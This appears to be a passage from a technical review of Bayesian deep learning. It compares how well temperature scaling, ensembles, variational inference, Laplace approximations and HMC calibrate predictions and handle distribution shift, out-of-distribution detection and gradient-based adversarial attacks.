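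Samplawski and colleagues conclude that if the main goal is calibrated probabilities, it is probably better to collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. They see more use for Bayesian methods in choosing which examples people should label next. In one such test, they started with 10 labelled examples and repeatedly added the 10 on which the sampled adapters' predictions disagreed most. All the Bayesian methods except the Laplace approximation reached a lower NLL than ordinary fine-tuning.

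Results from other groups depend on the model and the variant, so a Laplace approximation can be among the best calibrated methods in one study and the worst in another. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports an average ECE of 5.0% for its method on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 4.8% for a Laplace approximation that was 1.8 points less accurate.

### What each method costs

Temperature scaling needs one extra pass over the validation data and a search for one number, and prediction takes as long as before. All the other methods need more computation at some stage. In the language-model benchmark, a typical training run took only 5 to 20 minutes, so even an ensemble of ten adapters was practical to train. Prediction was the larger burden, because every method that samples adapters runs the whole model once per sample, ten times in this case. Running the samples one after another keeps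 peak memory at the level of a single adapter.

The Laplace approximation needs a lot of memory, and the amount rises quickly with model size. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced ScalaBL, the approximation didn't fit on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory for a model with 32 billion parameters. BLoB fit, but it added 2,560 times as many parameters as ScalaBL for similar results.

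For networks trained from scratch, variational inference can use far fewer computing resources than an ensemble. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) wrote each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and learned a distribution over the thin matrices. They trained a small transformer to judge whether film reviews were positive.

| Method | Parameters | Training time | Accuracy | NLL |
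|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank variational inference | 1.5 million | 8.2 minutes | 80.6% | 0.527 |
| Ordinary variational inference | 19.8 million | 23.1 minutes | 75.2% | 0.552 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 49.6 million | 64.7 minutes | 82.5% | 0.434 |

The ensemble took eight times as much training time as the low-rank method and gave clearly better predictions. A single ordinary network with 9.9 million parameters also beat both variational methods, with an NLL of 0.490. The low-rank method used less compute but did not improve the probabilities.

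On a second task, predicting deaths in intensive care, the ensemble again had a better NLL than either variational method (0.300 against 0.401 and 0.433). All three methods ranked patients well, but predicting the overall death rate of 8.4% for every patient would have given a better NLL, about 0.288. A simple correction on held-out data would probably close this gap.

The ensemble's intervals for air pollution in Beijing contained only 31% of the true values, compared with 79% for the low-rank method. Each member appears to predict only a single value, so the intervals reflect disagreement between members but leave out measurement noise. An ensemble whose members also predict a variance, as in the regression networks described at the start, would avoid this error with almost no extra computation.

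## Does sampling still help when test data differ from training data?

Accurate sampling helps less when test data differ from training data, and it can make predictions worse. On clean CIFAR-10 images, averaging networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) was six percentage points more accurate than one ordinarily trained network. On corrupted images, the two were about equally accurate. Deep ensembles and less exact samplers were less affected by the corruption. The main explanation is that the training data leave some weights undetermined, so those weights stay random in the posterior and start to affect predictions when the inputs change.

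Researchers use "robustness" to mean three different abilities: keeping probabilities calibrated when familiar objects look different, recognising inputs that belong to none of the model's classes, and resisting inputs that someone has altered to mislead the model. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

### Calibration on corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on clean images and tested them on corrupted test images. They used 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities each. Blurring a picture of a cat doesn't change its correct label, so this is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels doesn't.

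Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the corruption became more intense. Ideally, a model's confidence would fall as fast as its accuracy. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
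| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Variational inference, last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped with mild corruption but left large calibration errors when the corruption was severe, because it uses one number fitted on clean data. Suppose a two-class network gives its predictions a score of 4 on clean images and is right 90% of the time. The best temperature is then 1.82, which lowers the confidence from 98% to 90%. On corrupted images, the score might fall only to 3.5 while accuracy drops to 70%. The same temperature then gives a confidence of 87%, 17 points too high. Calibrating these predictions would take a temperature of 4.13, but finding that value would require labelled corrupted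 images.

Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues simulated a change in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements by randomly replacing some of the categories that describe each example. The median ECE was higher with temperature scaling (0.113) than without it (0.097).

Deep ensembles stayed better calibrated on images because their members' predictions differ more when an image is hard to read, which lowers the averaged confidence. The larger number of weights doesn't seem to be the reason, since a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated. Five members gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. On the advertising data, the ensemble's median ECE was no better than a single network's, although its negative log-likelihood was much lower (0.552 against 0.788).

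Methods that made only the last layer random improved calibration little or not at all on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This fits the concern that a corruption can damage all the sampled networks at once, because they share one set of features. The ranking of methods also depended on the dataset. Variational inference was the most robust method on rotated and shifted MNIST digits, but not on CIFAR-10, and the researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet. They did not test any Markov chain samplers.

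### HMC on corrupted images

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* repeated the corruption test on CIFAR-10 with HMC and several samplers that need less computation. The table gives accuracy on clean images and accuracy averaged over all corruption types and intensities.

| Method | Clean | Corrupted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 78.2% | 11.2 |
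| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 76.4% | 13.2 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| Cyclical, preconditioned SGHMC | 87.5% | 73.4% | 14.0 |
| SGD, one network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |

HMC lost the most accuracy on corrupted images, and a single network trained with SGD beat it when the corruption was severe. Under the strongest pixelation, HMC classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for a single network. HMC's log-likelihoods were also poor, but its ECE results were mixed, so its clearest failure was in accuracy, and it was not consistently more overconfident than the other methods.

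A closer match to HMC did not make a sampler more robust. On corrupted images, cyclical SGHMC's predictions were closer to HMC's than SGLD's were, but they were less accurate than SGLD's. The researchers suggest that when approximate Bayesian methods do well on corrupted data, it may be a sign that they approximate the posterior poorly.

Cooling the posterior helped in one small experiment. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST digits and added random noise to the test images. At a high noise level, the SGD network classified nearly 60% of the images correctly, while a single network sampled by HMC at T = 1 classified about 20% correctly. At T = 0.001, HMC did about as well as SGD. The researchers expected cooling to help on corrupted CIFAR-10 images too, but did not test it.

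*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used HMC to sample from a cooled posterior (T = 0.01) for a smaller convolutional network. Cooling improved accuracy on noisy images but brought only a marginal gain over all the corruptions, and it made predictions on clean images significantly worse. Cooling is therefore not a general remedy when test data differ from training data.

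### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

The same follow-up explains why accurate sampling is fragile. The corner pixels of MNIST images are black, with a value of 0, in every training example. The first layer multiplies each of these "dead" pixels by a weight, and the product is always 0, so the weight has no effect on how well the network fits the training data. Write $w_k$ for this weight and $w_{\text{rest}}$ for all the others. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of the rest, then

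$$p(w_k, w_{\text{rest}} \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\mathcal{D} \mid w_{\text{rest}})\, p(w_{\text{rest}}) \times p(w_k).$$

The likelihood doesn't contain $w_k$, so the posterior for $w_k$ is the same as its prior, however many training images of this kind there are. Training with weight decay instead pushes $w_k$ towards zero, because the only term in the loss that contains $w_k$ is the penalty $w_k^2/(2\alpha^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the prior's standard deviation.

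These two treatments give the same predictions as long as the pixel stays at 0. Suppose some dead pixels have the value 1 at test time. Consider a two-class model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with $\alpha = 1$, and suppose the other pixels give the predicted class a score of 3. Each dead pixel that switches on adds an independent random number with variance 1 to each sampled network's score. MacKay's approximation then gives the averaged probability.

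| Dead pixels switched on | Variance added to the score | Trained network | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.62 |

If the digit is still easy to read and the model is right 95% of the time, the posterior average is severely underconfident. The calibration guarantee doesn't rule this out, because although it allows the distribution of inputs to change, it assumes that the true weights are a typical draw from the prior. If corner pixels really had random effects on the label, 0.62 would be the correct confidence. But a bright speck in the corner is unrelated to which digit someone wrote, so the true weight is 0. The prior is therefore wrong, and the training data can't correct it.

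In this simple model, the extra randomness lowers confidence but never changes the predicted class. A network with hidden layers can also lose accuracy, because ReLU units turn symmetric noise in their inputs into a higher average output. Suppose class A leads class B by 2.5 on a clean image, and five hidden units that would add to B's score are off, each with an input of −2. If 100 dead pixels switch on, each unit's input gets noise with a standard deviation of 10. Each unit is then on in 42% of the sampled networks and adds 3.07 to B's score on average. Only about 13% of the sampled networks still predict A, so the average prediction changes to B. The dead pixels don't affect the trained network, which still predicts A.

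Izmailov and colleagues checked this explanation on MNIST. Along directions in which the training images hardly vary, the first-layer weights sampled by HMC had almost exactly the same spread as the prior, while the trained network's weights were close to zero. When they added noise to the test images along the 50 directions with the least variation, HMC's accuracy fell but the trained network's did not. Along the 50 directions with the most variation, the two were about equally robust to noise.

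### Beyond dead pixels

Pixels that vary can also cause this problem. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. The posterior keeps the prior's full spread for the difference, which affects predictions on any test image where the two pixels differ. Izmailov and colleagues proved this for any exact linear relation among the inputs. For convolutional layers, the relation has to hold within the small patches that each filter covers.

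Whether a corruption breaks the relations between neighbouring pixels helps predict how much damage it does. Random noise breaks them, and it hurt HMC badly. Moving a digit sideways leaves the patches unchanged, and HMC coped well with it when the network was convolutional.

Small training sets should make the problem worse, because the data vary in fewer directions when there are fewer images. On ordinary MNIST test images, HMC was 53.4% accurate with 50 training images, while a single trained network was 66.4% accurate. With 100 training images, the accuracies were 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 both were about 90%. These results are a reason to be cautious about using Bayesian networks on very small datasets, where people most often recommend them. The test used independent normal priors, and a better prior could change the result.

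A shortage of samples doesn't explain HMC's poor results. On MNIST digits with altered brightness, HMC's accuracy was 23.7% with 10 samples and 23.4% with 1,200. Longer runs helped somewhat with other corruptions, but 100 samples were usually enough to show the pattern.

### Why ensembles and some approximations are less affected

Each member of a deep ensemble is trained with weight decay, so the weights that the training data don't determine are close to zero. Even without weight decay, these weights usually start small, and training doesn't move them. The members still disagree, but mostly about features that vary in the training data.

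In the earlier example with two inputs that are always equal during training, mean-field variational inference understated the uncertainty about the difference between their weights. This error keeps predictions stable when the inputs stop being equal. It doesn't help with dead pixels, because their weights are independent, so the approximation can represent them exactly and gives them the full spread of the prior.

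The next table compares three methods on a fully connected network trained on MNIST.

| Test images | One trained network | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

Variational inference was much more robust to noise than HMC, as the theory predicts, though less robust than the single network. Izmailov and colleagues explain why ensembles, variational inference, dropout and SWAG are robust, but the theory accounts less well for SGLD, which was the most accurate method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images even though it is designed to sample the same posterior as HMC. Undetermined weights therefore explain a good part of HMC's weakness, but probably not all the differences between samplers.

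### Changing the prior

If the prior is at fault, a better one should help. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior for the first layer, which they call EmpCov, that follows the variation in the training images:

$$p(w^1) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The weights can vary a lot in directions where the inputs do, but have a variance of only $\epsilon$ in directions where the inputs never vary. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, switching on 100 dead pixels would add a variance of 0.01 to the score in the example above, and the averaged probability would stay at 0.95. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

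The new prior made HMC more accurate on most corruptions of CIFAR-10, and on MNIST with a fully connected network. HMC with this prior was the only Bayesian version that consistently matched deep ensembles on log-likelihood and ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10. With the standard normal prior, HMC had a better ECE than a single network on average in these tests, but a much worse ECE than the deep ensemble under severe corruption. It was worse calibrated than even the single network on the strongest pixelation and on one kind of noise.

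The EmpCov prior helps with only some kinds of corruption. With a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3% but did little for brightness and fog. These corruptions add roughly the same amount $c$ to every pixel, which changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights. A large shift can push the output below zero everywhere, so the ReLU units that follow output only zeros. Another prior, designed to keep this sum near zero, let HMC do about as well as a single network or better on all but two MNIST corruptions, though it did not help with Gaussian noise.

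EmpCov can also reduce accuracy. In one test, the researchers added to the training images a group of pixels that revealed the right answer, then removed them from the test images. The added pixels varied strongly during training, so EmpCov allowed large weights on them. A fully connected network reached 87.0% accuracy with EmpCov, compared with 90.8% with the standard prior. Both new priors rely on a guess about how the test data will differ from the training data, and they help little if that guess is wrong.

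### Changes that occur in real data

Artificial corruptions are easy to control but may not resemble the changes that models encounter in use. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested Bayesian approximations on six datasets from WILDS, a collection with changes that occur in practice. The tasks include identifying animals in photographs from cameras in new locations and predicting the star ratings of product reviews by people with no reviews in the training data.

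They measured calibration with a signed version of ECE, which leaves out the absolute value:

$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr).$$

A negative signed error means a model is mostly overconfident, and a positive one means it is mostly underconfident. In the first ECE example, with 60 predictions at 0.95 and 40 at 0.70, the signed error is −0.08. If the less confident group were right 85% of the time, the errors would cancel to 0. Seligmann and colleagues therefore report the ordinary ECE as well. They found that the two were usually nearly the same size, because most models were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all their predictions.

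On the three image classification tasks, ensembles were clearly more accurate and better calibrated than single approximations. Ensembles of networks that each had their own approximate posterior, such as SWAG or dropout, were only slightly better than an ordinary deep ensemble. Ensembles were typically less confident than single models, so they tended to be underconfident when the single models were already well calibrated. On the animal photographs, a last-layer Laplace approximation was the best calibrated single model, and an ensemble of these models was the most underconfident ensemble.

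Ensembles did not help on the two text tasks, which used a pretrained transformer. Seligmann and colleagues suspect this is because all the members start from the same pretrained weights and end up in the same region of weight space. Samplawski and colleagues' ensembles of language-model adapters also did little for calibration on small datasets. But a shared starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the image ensembles also started from the same pretrained weights and still did well. Variational inference in the last layer gave the best accuracy on text but was no better calibrated than ordinary training. On the product reviews, it was significantly more overconfident.

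The study did not run any Markov chain samplers on these tasks. It used HMC only as a reference on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where SWAG, dropout and one form of variational inference came closer to HMC's predictions than deep ensembles did. Closeness to HMC measures how well a method approximates the posterior, but it is not a reason to prefer the method here, because HMC itself predicts poorly on these images.

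Seligmann and colleagues left a seventh dataset out of their main comparison because they found that much of the drop in performance on it came from batch normalisation, not from the change in the data.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on animals and vehicles has no correct class for a picture of a house number, so calibration doesn't apply in the usual sense. Researchers instead test whether the model is less confident on such images than on familiar ones. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC), which is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

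The HMC study trained on CIFAR-10 and used images from CIFAR-100 and from SVHN, the house-number dataset, as unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC was slightly better than the deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with the clearest advantage on house numbers. The random weights that harm accuracy on noisy images may help with this, because they make the sampled networks disagree about unusual inputs. But ODIN and Mahalanobis, two methods designed for the task, did far better on house numbers. The Mahalanobis method tests familiarity more directly, by measuring how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images.

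D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even exact Bayesian inference doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs. If a model has only two candidate functions, which give different answers for every input, a few training examples can rule one out. The epistemic uncertainty then disappears everywhere, including for inputs unlike any in the training data. High uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs requires many functions that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere, and whether the model contains them depends on the prior.

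Two regression models with exact posteriors show the effect of the prior. Both are trained on one point at $x = -2$ and one at $x = 2$, with a noise variance of 0.01. One is a straight line with a random slope and offset, each with prior variance 1. The other is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, in which the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$ is $\exp(-(x - x')^2/2)$, which fades with distance. The table gives the variance of the predicted function.

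| Input | Straight line | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (training point) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0 (gap between the points) | 0.005 | 0.964 |
| 10 (far away) | 0.130 | 1.000 |

The Gaussian process gives uncertain predictions wherever there are no data. The straight-line model's predictions are most certain in the middle of the gap, although there are no data there. This certainty is justified if the true function is a straight line, but it does not help detect unfamiliar inputs.

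Neural networks fall somewhere between these cases. With infinitely wide layers and a suitable prior, a Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process, so D'Angelo and Henning could calculate its posterior exactly instead of sampling it. With common activation functions, the uncertainty still did not follow the distribution of the training inputs. Networks of ordinary width, which they sampled with HMC, behaved similarly. So a better sampler wouldn't fix this weakness. Some designs, such as networks built from bell-shaped units, come closer to the Gaussian process in the table.

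D'Angelo and Henning also describe a trade-off between generalising to new inputs and detecting unfamiliar ones. A prior that helps a model generalise makes it more certain about inputs it hasn't seen, but the model must be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs to detect them. The two aims conflict unless the prior can distinguish the new inputs on which the model should generalise from those it should reject.

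Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to classify DNA sequences from 10 groups of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those groups and 60 unfamiliar ones. Deep ensembles did best of the methods compared, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Inputs designed to mislead

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has changed slightly to cause an error. A simple attack uses the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the input:

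$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\bigr).$$

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, repeats this in many smaller steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit.

Carbone and colleagues proved in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) that Bayesian networks resist such attacks in the limit of unlimited data and very large networks. The dead pixel gives some intuition for why. Each sampled network has a different random weight for it, and these weights average to zero, so the gradient of the averaged prediction with respect to that pixel is also zero. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore can't tell which way to change the pixel. The paper and a follow-up, *On the Robustness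 of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), also reported robustness in experiments with small networks.

A zero gradient doesn't guarantee that a prediction will stay the same when the input changes, though. In the earlier table, the gradient for every dead pixel is zero when all the pixels are 0, but switching on 100 of them still lowers the averaged probability from 0.95 to 0.62. The theorem also gives little information about networks of practical size trained on limited data.

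Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, re-examined the experimental claims. They accept the theoretical argument about vanishing gradients, but found errors in the code behind several earlier experiments. The evidence of robustness disappeared once they fixed these errors. One common mistake was to average the gradients of the separate networks' losses, instead of attacking the loss of the averaged prediction, which is what the Bayesian model uses. This usually weakens the attack, which can make a model look more robust than it is.

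Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using HMC, dropout and two kinds of variational inference. Relatively simple attacks defeated all of them, including those sampled with HMC. Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers also got past detectors based on the model's uncertainty, so uncertainty did not rise noticeably on the altered images. In 2021, Blaas had also found no difference in robustness between a network sampled with HMC and an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

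An attacker can also target the network's uncertainty. Some systems decline to answer when the entropy of the prediction is above a threshold, so that a person can take over. Feng and colleagues altered ordinary images so that such a system rejected them as unfamiliar, and its detection of unfamiliar images failed completely. They conclude that Bayesian networks have no meaningful built-in robustness to attack. Adversarial training, which includes altered inputs in the training data, is the defence that has lasted.
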